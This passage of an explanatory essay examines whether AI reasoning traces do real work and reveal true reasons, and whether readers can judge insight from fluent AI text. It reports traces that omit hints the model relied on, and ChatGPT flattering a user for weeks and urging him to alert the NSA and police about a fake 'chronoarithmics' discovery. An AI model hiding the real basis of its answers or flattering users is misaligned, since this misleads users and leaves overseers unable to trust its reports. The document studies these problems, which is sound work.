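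The networks trained on wrong traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as those trained on correct traces. On cave-like mazes unlike those in training, the second type of network scored 95.4% with wrong traces and 62.1% with correct ones. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, the accuracy of the random-wall network trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the proportion of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is roughly what to expect if only the answer earns a reward.

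Another result suggests how the wrong traces might help. On a smaller training set, swapping a few of the traces made the network less accurate, but swapping more of them eventually restored or improved on the original accuracy. Kambhampati and colleagues, who think traces work by making retrieval easier, conclude that a trace needs to follow a consistent pattern more than it needs to be right. A simpler explanation, which fits theirs, is that a network can learn either to use a trace or to ignore it and use the space to compute, as with dots, and that it can do neither reliably when most traces are right and some are wrong.

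This is good evidence that a trace doesn't have to make sense to help, but weaker evidence about a network that has learned from traces that do make sense. On mazes without loops, about 98% of the correct paths from the network trained on correct traces came with a completely valid search, and the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if someone had altered that search while the network was using it. The network also writes its path through the maze as a long list of moves, one at a time, so it can do some of its step-by-step work in the answer itself, which it couldn't do if the answer were a single number.

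### Steps that change nothing

A trace can do real work as a whole and still contain many sentences that do none. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, gave every step in a trace a score. The researchers cut the trace off after the step, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability p that it would give the same answer as it did after the full trace. Then they slightly changed the numbers in that step and recorded the new probability, p′. They did this once with the earlier steps intact (p₁ and p₁′) and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed as well (p₀ and p₀′). The score is the average effect:

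score = ½(|p₁ − p₁′| + |p₀ − p₀′|).

The researchers need the second measurement because a check can seem useless when the earlier steps are right but still correct the answer when one of them is wrong. In an invented example, altering a check lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they are not. The check scores ½(0.01 + 0.40), or about 0.2. The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

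On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. The scores were informative. The Nvidia model kept most of its accuracy after the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of its steps, but quickly lost it when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. (The abstract also claims that training a model on shortened traces cut its reasoning by 66%. The paper's own figures, 732 tokens before and 488 after, make it a third.)

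Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one type of case, the team put errors into the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer. Pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with high-scoring steps made it use the check in up to about 51% of these cases. So a trace can contain a correct check that has no effect on the answer, even when the model is capable of using it.

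A low score doesn't show that a step is decorative, however. The method changes numbers, and a sentence that proposes a new approach often has none. A model may also detect that an altered number is wrong and ignore it, which would give a useful step a low score. Traces also contain repetition. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or rewording a single step made no meaningful difference in the vast majority of cases, and explains that the model could recover the answer from other steps. A step may therefore contribute to the answer even if removing it changes nothing.

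### Sentences that steer the rest

Cutting off a trace and demanding an answer also misses any sentence whose benefit comes later. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model carry on instead. They went back to a point just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times, and did the same from just after the sentence. From the first group they kept only the runs in which the model had written something with a different meaning in that place. A sentence is important if the two groups end in different answers. To measure the difference they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

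importance = Σ p′(a) ln(p′(a)/p(a)),

where p(a) is the proportion of runs that end in answer a with the sentence, p′(a) is the proportion without it, and the sum covers all the answers. Suppose 80% of runs reach the right answer with the sentence and 30% without it, and all the rest give the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the sentence makes no difference, it is 0.

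They applied this to 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote on ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that planned, expressed doubt or backtracked influenced the outcome more than calculations did. When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the most influence. The two results are compatible because a calculation supplies the number, but once the model has chosen a plan, it would nearly always have done that calculation anyway.

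One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially leaned towards 20. But 6 in binary is 110, so the first digit needs only three binary digits and the right answer is 19. The model's chances of getting this right fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when it turned to converting the number to decimal first. It then calculated that the number is 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, found that this conflicted with 20, and checked its arithmetic. Forcing an immediate answer after sentence 13 would have hidden all this, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

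In sentence 13, the model decides to do the calculation the long way. That decision led to the answer, but it is hardly an insight. The idea that explains the answer, that leading zeros don't count, appears in sentence 66, long after the model had found 19. It may have stopped the model from going back to 20, but it didn't produce the answer. A reader looking for the insight that did would probably choose sentence 66 by mistake.

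Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, and they picked problems that the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, where turning points are most likely. Their method can also make an important sentence look unimportant, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines after the sentence is removed. To address this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted the attempts this took. In their tests, which were about decisions rather than mathematics, key planning sentences were hard to remove, but removing them had a large effect.

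The same study suggests that many earlier experiments underestimated how much traces affect a model's decisions. Researchers have often edited traces by hand, for example by inserting a sentence of their own. Such edits had small and unstable effects on the decisions. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model had produced them at that point, apparently because it tended to ignore or soon override text that didn't fit what it was doing.

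### Hints that the trace leaves out

To test whether a trace gives the real reasons for an answer, researchers usually add a hint to the question and, when the model follows it, check whether the trace mentions the hint. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with reasoning models in 2025, the traces often left out hints the models had relied on. Brauer and colleagues summarise the results by how often traces mentioned the hints, which was often below 20% of the time in some settings but substantially higher in others.

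Reasoning models still acknowledge hints more often than ordinary models do, according to Chua and Evans (2025) in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* But *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, it makes insight harder to identify from traces, because models would be most likely to leave out the help they received. A half-remembered proof from training could work like a helpful hint, and the trace might then present a mostly recalled proof as a discovery.

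A trace that hides its reasons may still help produce the answer. Macar and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions that came with a hint for a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, and for each one they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of the trace, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the trace.

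The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the professor's answer, although it had never seen the hint. The effect usually built up gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had apparently influenced which facts the model recalled and how it weighed them when it wrote the trace. It had also made the model less likely to reconsider, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. The second claim was therefore true of these traces, because the meaning of the text helped produce the answer, but the third was false, because the text left out where the bias came from.

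A hint test works because the researchers planted the cause of the answer. When a model produces a new proof, there is no planted cause, so the trace can only be compared with the computation inside the model. Researchers made this kind of comparison when they found that Claude had not added 36 and 59 in the way it described. A correct answer doesn't show that the trace is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, but it found no consistently clear link between faithfulness and correctness.

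### From small models to the largest

Most of these experiments used open models, many of them small, so the results may not carry over to other models. The clearest example is that the leading commercial models gained nothing from filler dots in 2023, but less than three years later a newer model did benefit from filler. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qwen 3 480B, another very large model, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

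Idle steps seem to become less common in larger models, but they don't disappear. Zhao and colleagues tested models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, so this result at least comes from models close to the frontier. The maze result is the least likely to carry over to such models. Valmeekam and colleagues used networks with about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and trained them only on mazes. They got largely similar results when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same material. But a large model has learned from an enormous amount of text what usually follows "therefore" and "prime", and using those words as people do could help it much more.

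The theoretical limits apply to transformers of every size, but in practice they affect large models less on short problems. In He and colleagues' experiments, networks with more layers could follow longer lists of instructions without writing a trace. A frontier model may therefore be able to work out the answer to a school problem before it writes any working. It almost certainly can't do that with a research proof that takes hundreds of dependent steps. So the text may matter least in the traces that outsiders can study most easily, such as those on MATH-500 problems.

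### When an insightful sentence has done the work

These experiments suggest a test for a single sentence. An insightful sentence did the work if removing or reversing its idea changes the outcome and a paraphrase does not. Suppose a model is trying to prove that dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing, and after several failures it writes "Let's colour the squares." Researchers with access to the model could proceed like this:

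1. Restart the model just after the sentence 100 times and count the correct proofs. Say there are 70.
2. Restart it just before the sentence, and discard any run in which colouring comes up, then or later. Say that 15 of every 100 remaining runs succeed.
3. Put the opposite idea in its place, for example that colouring is a dead end, and count again.
4. Put the same idea in other words, for example "Divide the squares into two kinds so that neighbours always differ", and count again.

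If the fourth figure is close to 70 and the second and third are far below it, then the idea made the difference, and not the space it took up or the particular words. Other results would mean something else:

| Without the idea | With a paraphrase | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls | Success holds | The idea did the work |
| Success falls | Success falls | The exact wording did the work, or any interference upsets the model |
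| Success holds | Success holds | The sentence was idle, or the model had another way to the proof |

The first row requires a large drop in successes because, with 100 runs, a small drop such as 70 to 62 could plausibly be due to chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a drop from 70 to 15.

The second step takes the most work because an idea that matters tends to come back. It is also biased, because runs in which colouring never comes up may already have gone wrong for other reasons, which would make the sentence look more important than it was. Reversing the sentence has a different weakness. A model that reads "colouring is a dead end" may obey it, which would show that the model follows instructions in its own trace but not that it needed the original idea.

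Paraphrasing a trace also tends to shorten the model's reasoning and make its answers less accurate, according to *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). A drop in success after a paraphrase therefore doesn't prove that the model was relying on a private code in the original wording. Macar and colleagues' results suggest taking the paraphrases from the model's own alternative continuations instead of writing them by hand. Researchers should also reword a few routine sentences elsewhere in the trace to measure how much harm rewording does on its own.

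All of this requires the raw trace and the ability to restart the model partway through it. For leading commercial models, only the companies have both. They could test any trace they publish by having the model attempt the problem a few hundred more times.

A sentence that passed would have helped to produce the answer in that model on that problem, but it might not be an honest account of where the idea came from. The traces that followed the professor's hint might well pass as a whole, since their content moved the model towards the professor's answer even though none of them mentioned the professor.

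## Whether readers can recognise insight on the page

Hardly anyone outside the companies that build leading models can restart one partway through its trace and count the outcomes. Other readers have only the text, and they judge it much as they would judge a colleague's notes. This works fairly well with human authors. A person has to know which step of a proof is hard, which steps are routine and where a reader is likely to object in order to write about it clearly, and someone who knows all that usually understands the proof. Good writing also takes time, and few people spend that time on an idea they have not thought through.

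Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. In his view, models are much better at sounding right than at being right.

### What a broken signal costs

Some invented figures illustrate what Tao's remark would mean for a reader. Suppose that 1,000 ideas are in circulation and 100 of them are sound. At first, 80% of the sound ideas and 10% of the unsound ones come in prose that reads as insightful. Then everyone starts writing with a language model, and those shares rise to 95% and 90%.

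| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound ideas with insightful prose | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Unsound ideas with insightful prose | 90 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Chance that an idea with insightful prose is sound | 80 of 170, or 47% | 95 of 905, or 10% |
| Chance that an idea without it is sound | 20 of 830, or 2% | 5 of 95, or 5% |

Before the change, sound ideas were 8 times as likely as unsound ones to be written in insightful-sounding prose, so reading such a passage raised the chance that its idea was sound from 10% to 47%. The ratio is now about 1.06, so insightful-sounding prose barely raises that chance, even though sound ideas are now better written. Clumsy prose is still weak evidence that an idea is unsound, but only 95 of the 1,000 ideas are still written that way.

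Writing that takes little effort can also do harm by increasing the number of bad ideas. If only 1% of ideas were sound, finding one in insightful prose would raise the chance that it was sound to just 7%, even if sound ideas were still eight times as likely as unsound ones to be written that way.

These figures show how the signal could fail, but whether it has depends on how often unsound ideas impress readers and which readers they impress.

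### Random sentences that sound deep

Some readers find depth in randomly generated sentences. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took examples from two websites that combine vague, spiritual-sounding words at random into grammatical sentences. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is typical. In the first of four studies, 280 University of Waterloo students rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" (2) and "fairly" (3) profound, and each sentence averaged reliably above 2.

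The scale and instructions probably raised this figure. Four of the five options describe a sentence as at least somewhat profound, and the instructions asked students to think about what each sentence might mean. The differences between students are more informative. Those who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33), as did those with larger vocabularies (−0.37). Pennycook and colleagues suggest that when reflective people can't find a meaning, they are more likely than others to blame the sentence rather than themselves.

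Unlike these sentences, a trace about number fields makes definite claims that a specialist can check. A reader who doesn't know the mathematics can't check them, so she is in roughly the same position as the students, reading sentences that sound meaningful but that she can't follow. She has more reason than the students to blame herself for not understanding, since most mathematics that she can't follow is sound.

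### Ideas that experts rated as novel

Experts should be harder to impress. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 natural language processing researchers and paid each to write one research proposal within ten days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics, all about new ways of prompting language models. It produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. A group of 79 researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

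Across 298 reviews, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference held up under three ways of analysing the scores. The reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was statistically significant.

Polished prose can't explain the result, because a language model had rewritten every proposal in the same style. In a small check afterwards, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. The study therefore tests whether experts can recognise a good idea without clues from the wording, which is harder than not being swayed by good writing.

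Reviewers seem to have found it hard to judge which ideas were best. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed about which ideas belonged near the top and which near the bottom. They agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers at two large AI conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time about finished papers. The reviewers' overall scores for ideas closely followed their scores for excitement (a correlation of 0.85) and novelty (0.73), but were almost unrelated to their scores for feasibility (0.10).

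The human ideas were not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study compared these ordinary human ideas with the model's top-ranked ideas from a very large search.

### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

The follow-up is more revealing because it tested the ideas themselves. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. The researchers spent an average of about 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data but not the central method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI.

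| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

On all four measures, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones. The AI ideas started well ahead and finished slightly behind, but that final difference is not statistically reliable when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't show that they were worse. It does show that their early lead was illusory, or at least that it didn't last once the ideas were carried out.

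The written comments help explain why. At the proposal stage, reviewers often praised an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that if the experiments succeeded, the paper would deserve a place at any conference. Reviewers who had the results could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

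Some of the loss came from plans that sounded better than they were. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Another excited reviewers with a study in which native speakers would judge the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and the new reviewers complained about the substitution. Six of the AI ideas lost a human study in this way. When Si and colleagues removed all six, the AI ideas still fell significantly further than the human ones.

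The first scores predicted the second poorly, which is the most worrying result for anyone who has to choose between ideas by reading them. For AI ideas, the correlation was −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement. For human ideas, it was 0.16 and 0.21. The study had so few ideas, and its reviewers agreed so little, that it could have missed a moderate correlation, though it is unlikely to have missed a strong one.

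The ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting methods. A newer model may propose ideas that hold up better. The reviewers' ratings were little better at predicting how the human ideas would turn out than how the model's would, so their difficulty had more to do with the task than with the model.

### Looking for the source

The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty after they were carried out, even though carrying out an idea shouldn't make it less original. Perhaps this is because a finished paper is easier to compare with earlier papers than a proposal is. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents had copied from existing work, and to find the source.

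The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from the program that Si's group had used, four examples that Si's group had published, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. They gave a document a score of 5 if each part of its method matched a part of one or two earlier papers, and a 4 if much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the supposed sources, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% when cases where these researchers could not be reached were included.

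Two of the four examples from Si's group were among the confirmed cases. One of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate the uncertainty in a language model's answers. Its steps matched those of a 2023 paper, but it sounds more insightful because it uses the term "resonance graph" where the earlier paper had "weighted adjacency matrix".

Automatic checks would not have helped much. For a separate test, GPT-4o disguised the ideas of 480 published papers. A model given both the disguised version and the original recognised the match about 89% of the time. When the model had to find the original through a search engine for scientific papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker that many universities use, detected none of the 36 disguised versions it received.

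The study's design probably inflates the rate of copying. People told to find copying may see it where it isn't, and in four cases the researchers whose work was said to have been copied lowered the expert's score by two points or more. Those researchers may have been too generous in turn, since it is flattering to have one's work copied. The experts also did not search human proposals in the same way, so nobody can tell from this study whether the model borrows more than people do.

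A copied idea can still be true, explanatory and not obvious, like the sentence about losing players that Ben copied onto his card. The reviewers who admired a copied proposal may have recognised a real insight and been wrong only about whose it was.

### Papers that persuaded nobody

Tao's claim that AI systems' answers "will always look convincing" is too strong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data starts receiving a different kind of data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 worth of its own computation and access to powerful processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the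 results as they would a conference submission.

The two reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and Viet Nguyen could not quickly tell what was important in it. The organisers had already asked for a more readable version because they found the first drafts inscrutable. A shorter test with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way.

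The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsh. But their main objections were specific. Nguyen pointed out that the model had tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed.

Both reviewers thought much better of the opening ideas, which they found reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The model then abandoned those ideas after small, weak experiments and retreated to narrower claims. The first day's plan was good, but it was little evidence of whether the model could tell a failed idea from a badly tested one. An expert who saw only that plan might have concluded that the model understood the problem.

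A copy of the model that saw only the finished document also reviewed the papers. It never recommended acceptance, even after many rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the hand-picked examples, but it listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the model writing the paper gave them all similar weight. Tao's terrible mathematician also emphasises the wrong things. On this evidence, a sense of what matters is harder for models to imitate than fluent prose, and readers may still learn something by looking for it.

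It isn't clear how good the model reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. In the 2024 study of research ideas, the best of five automatic judges agreed with the experts' ranking 53% of the time, and two did worse than guessing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites later work in which models' reviews focused on technical validity and gave less attention to novelty than experts' reviews did. Even a model that agreed with experts more often might be relying on a feature of the text that merely correlates with good work.

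None of these experiments measures how much style alone sways judges. Si's group made the style uniform instead of varying it. A direct test would take ideas already known to be sound or unsound, write up each one both plainly and impressively, and show each judge only one version of each idea. If the impressive versions of unsound ideas got more approval than the plain ones, style would be misleading the judges. In the test by Kambhampati's group, people accepted more wrong answers when they also saw a trace, which suggests that ordinary readers would be misled.

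### Three weeks of chronoarithmics

Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, had no expert to consult. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he remarked to ChatGPT that mathematics seemed to take "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT replied that this was "an incredibly insightful way to put it". Within 36 messages, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), it was telling him that he had pierced the veil and was saying what the most advanced thinkers were only beginning to whisper.

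Brooks had suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics", wrote code for it that he couldn't read, and told him it had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments. At ChatGPT's urging, he sent warnings to the American National Security Agency and the Canadian police. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reports that the conversations lasted 300 hours over 21 days and that he had no history of mental illness.

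He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, and once whether the whole thing might be role-play that existed only within the conversation. Each time, ChatGPT reassured him with a new, well-organised explanation. He sent screenshots to four friends, who were enthusiastic but did not know enough mathematics to check the theory. He also tried Google's Gemini, which replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory was viable. The expert reviewers' praise for research proposals was also conditional, but the score recorded the praise without the condition.

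Brooks stopped believing in the discovery on 24 May. He realised that his earlier questions to Gemini had been leading, so he described the case as a hypothetical and asked how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini answered that the chance it was real was close to zero. He spent half an hour passing each system's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT wrote that none of it was true. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the experience left him deeply shaken and that he is now in therapy. He is suing OpenAI.

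Brooks asked Gemini about chronoarithmics, a mathematical framework that supposedly let ChatGPT solve a well-known packing puzzle with historic efficiency. Gemini replied that ChatGPT had more likely misunderstood the problem and was mirroring its user's excitement. It did not at first point to a mistake in the framework itself. In the terms of the earlier example, Brooks had focused on the prose and ignored the 10%, which in his case was far smaller. ChatGPT's confession was as fluent as its praise. It wrote that it had seen "logic, pattern and structure" and had followed them, but nobody had more reason to believe this account of its workings than anything it had said before.

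This man's story shows that a reader can doubt a text repeatedly and still be taken in by it. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and the version of ChatGPT he used dates from spring 2025.

### Readers who test what they read

Experts can object that they never judged ideas by reading alone. A mathematician tries a new idea on a small case, weakens an assumption, or uses it to prove something else. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, the audience burst into applause. A reviewer who later examined the written proof found a serious flaw, and Live Science recounts that Wiles needed another year to repair it. On this view, people who probe, vary and use an idea judge it much better than people who only read it, and careful experts never relied on how a text reads, which AI has made an unreliable signal.

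Most of the evidence suggests that readers need to test or check an idea to judge whether it is insightful. Ideas that experts had admired on paper lost their lead after a hundred hours of work on them. Experts who searched for sources found copying in a proposal that earlier reviewers had passed. The flaw in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also came to light when someone checked the argument after hearing it presented.

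It is harder to establish how much better experts judge ideas when they investigate them than when they only read them. None of these studies took comparable experts, had some only read an idea and others investigate the same idea, and checked both groups' judgments against a known right answer. In the execution study, the second set of reviewers also only read, spending about 52 minutes on each paper, but those papers included results from other people who had tested the ideas. So reading may be a good way to judge an idea once someone has tested it and reported the results honestly.

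Reading was also enough to reject the two papers by Claude Opus 4.8, since a model that saw only the finished text reached the same verdict as the experts. Rejecting a paper is easier than accepting one, because a single fatal fault is enough to reject it, but a reader who finds none may have missed one.

Probing also fails if the model being tested supplies the answers. Brooks probed for three weeks by asking ChatGPT, and every question produced more of the same kind of text. A useful probe has a result that the model's text can't change, such as a calculation done elsewhere, an experiment, or a question whose answer the tester wrote down beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 90% of sound ideas pass such a probe and 10% of unsound ones do. If an idea had a 10% chance of being sound after a reader took its insightful prose into account, that chance would rise to 51% after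 it passed one probe and to 90% after two, provided that the second could catch flaws the first had missed.

Time is the greatest obstacle to testing ideas by carrying them out. Reviewers in the 2024 study spent about half an hour on each proposal, while carrying one out took about 100 hours. At that rate, trying all 200 distinct ideas that Claude produced on a single topic would take some 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Someone has to choose which few to try, probably by reading them, and the scores that experts gave after reading proposals were of little use.

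Some claims are much easier to test. A sceptic who didn't understand the theory could still check whether chronoarithmics can break modern encryption. She could encrypt a short message by a standard method, keep the key, and ask Brooks to read the message. Only one of the specialists he wrote to about encryption replied, and sent him puzzles of roughly this kind.

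## The trace behind the disproof of the unit distance conjecture

Experts could check the unit distance proof, which Brooks's friends could not do with chronoarithmics, and the proof held up. OpenAI also released the model's answer and a version of its trace, and nine mathematicians published their reactions. No other public case has so much insightful-sounding text alongside a verified discovery. To judge that text, readers need a rough idea of what the model found.

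### Erdős's grid

A row of n points, spaced one unit apart, has n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid has about 2n such pairs. In 1946 Erdős got more pairs from the same grid by choosing a longer distance and shrinking the grid until that distance was 1. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Half of them are 1 step away in one direction and 8 in the other, and the rest are 4 and 7 steps away. This gives about 8n pairs.

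The 16 steps come from factoring 65 in the complex numbers. 65 is 5 × 13, and each of these factors splits into a mirror pair, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a step, such as 4 + 7i or 8 − i. There are four ways to choose the factors, and each product can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gives 16 steps.

Each additional prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours. It also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to grow, and because the primes get larger, each doubling requires the grid to grow more than the last. The best total is about n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant and c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the maximum would be below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.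 The best upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, at about n^(4/3).

### Fixed primes and growing fields

The model also built unit distances by choosing factors from mirror pairs, but it kept the list of primes fixed and changed the number system. The degree of a number field is the number of independent parts its numbers have. Numbers of the form a + bi have two. In some fields of degree 2f, a single prime splits into f mirror pairs instead of one. The construction then works as follows:

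1. Fix t primes that all split in this way. Taking one factor from each pair gives 2^(tf) combinations.
2. Some combinations do not correspond to a number in the field. However, they fall into at most Hᶠ classes, where H is fixed, and dividing one combination by another in the same class does give a number. Dividing that number by its mirror image gives a number of size exactly 1. The largest class supplies at least (2ᵗ/H)ᶠ of these.
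3. Each number in the field has f complex values, much as √2 can stand for 1.414… or −1.414…. Use these values as coordinates, so that the numbers with a suitable fixed denominator form a lattice, a regular grid in f complex dimensions. Keep the points whose coordinates all lie within some distance R of a chosen centre.
4. The numbers from step 2 have size 1 in every coordinate, so adding one of them to a point often leads to another point inside the limits. Plot only the first coordinate of each point on the plane. No two points coincide, and each of these shifts becomes a step of length 1.

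As f grows, the number of points and the number of neighbours each point has both grow exponentially. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are n = 10ᶠ points and each has 1.1ᶠ neighbours. Since 1.1 is about 10^0.041, each point has about n^0.041 neighbours. The exponent of the total therefore stays at about 1.041 however large n becomes, which would make the conjecture false.

The difficulty is keeping H fixed while the degree grows. Number theorists already knew this was possible in Golod–Shafarevich towers, which are infinite sequences of fields, each containing the one before.

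The model's proof did not give a value for δ. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Sawin (2026) raised the exponent 1 + δ to more than 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. Either value of δ refutes the conjecture, but the factor n^δ reaches 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ points when δ is 0.014, while with the smaller δ n would need nearly 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

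### From the prompt to the published trace

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* describes how the proof came about. The company gave a general-purpose reasoning model a problem statement written by another AI. The prompt called for a proof or a disproof and specified that partial progress would not count. An automatic grader rated the model's answer as very likely correct, and people examined it closely only after that.

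The same paper reproduces the model's answer word for word, in about three dense pages, followed by a longer version that people edited. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI did not release the model's original output. That is true of the raw trace but not of the answer.

Alon and colleagues worked from a file whose mathematics the model had generated "in one shot" and which people had then improved with Codex. "One shot" means that nobody guided the model between the question and the answer. The model may not have had the idea at once, and it might not succeed on every attempt. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation.

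The published trace is a 125-page rewritten summary, so counting how often it contains "maybe" or "cannot be right" would reveal little about the model. The order of ideas is also uncertain, because editors who know how a search ended can easily make the steps leading there look tidier than they were. The released texts do establish that the model produced the mathematics in its answer.

### The enormous degree

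The passage that Alon and colleagues quote is on page 6. It follows an argument that the coordinates of any finite arrangement satisfy polynomial equations, so the best arrangements can use algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomials with whole-number coefficients). The model's text then raises the objection that the degree of these numbers may be enormous, raises the possibility that the degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples", and turns to number fields. Alon had remarked that problems of this kind are closely connected to number theory and algebraic geometry, because they concern the common roots of sets of polynomials.

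The two resemble each other in that both go from polynomial equations to number theory. But the model's last step is a guess, because an arrangement may need numbers of enormous degree without their degree producing any extra unit distances. The proof does use fields of enormous degree, but for a different reason, which is that a fixed prime can split into more and more pairs. The model guessed right, but its argument gave little support for the guess.

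The model had also tried number fields earlier. On pages 2 to 4 of the trace that OpenAI published, it tried several kinds of algebraic number. It even considered letting the degree grow, but dismissed the idea because the number of points would grow too.

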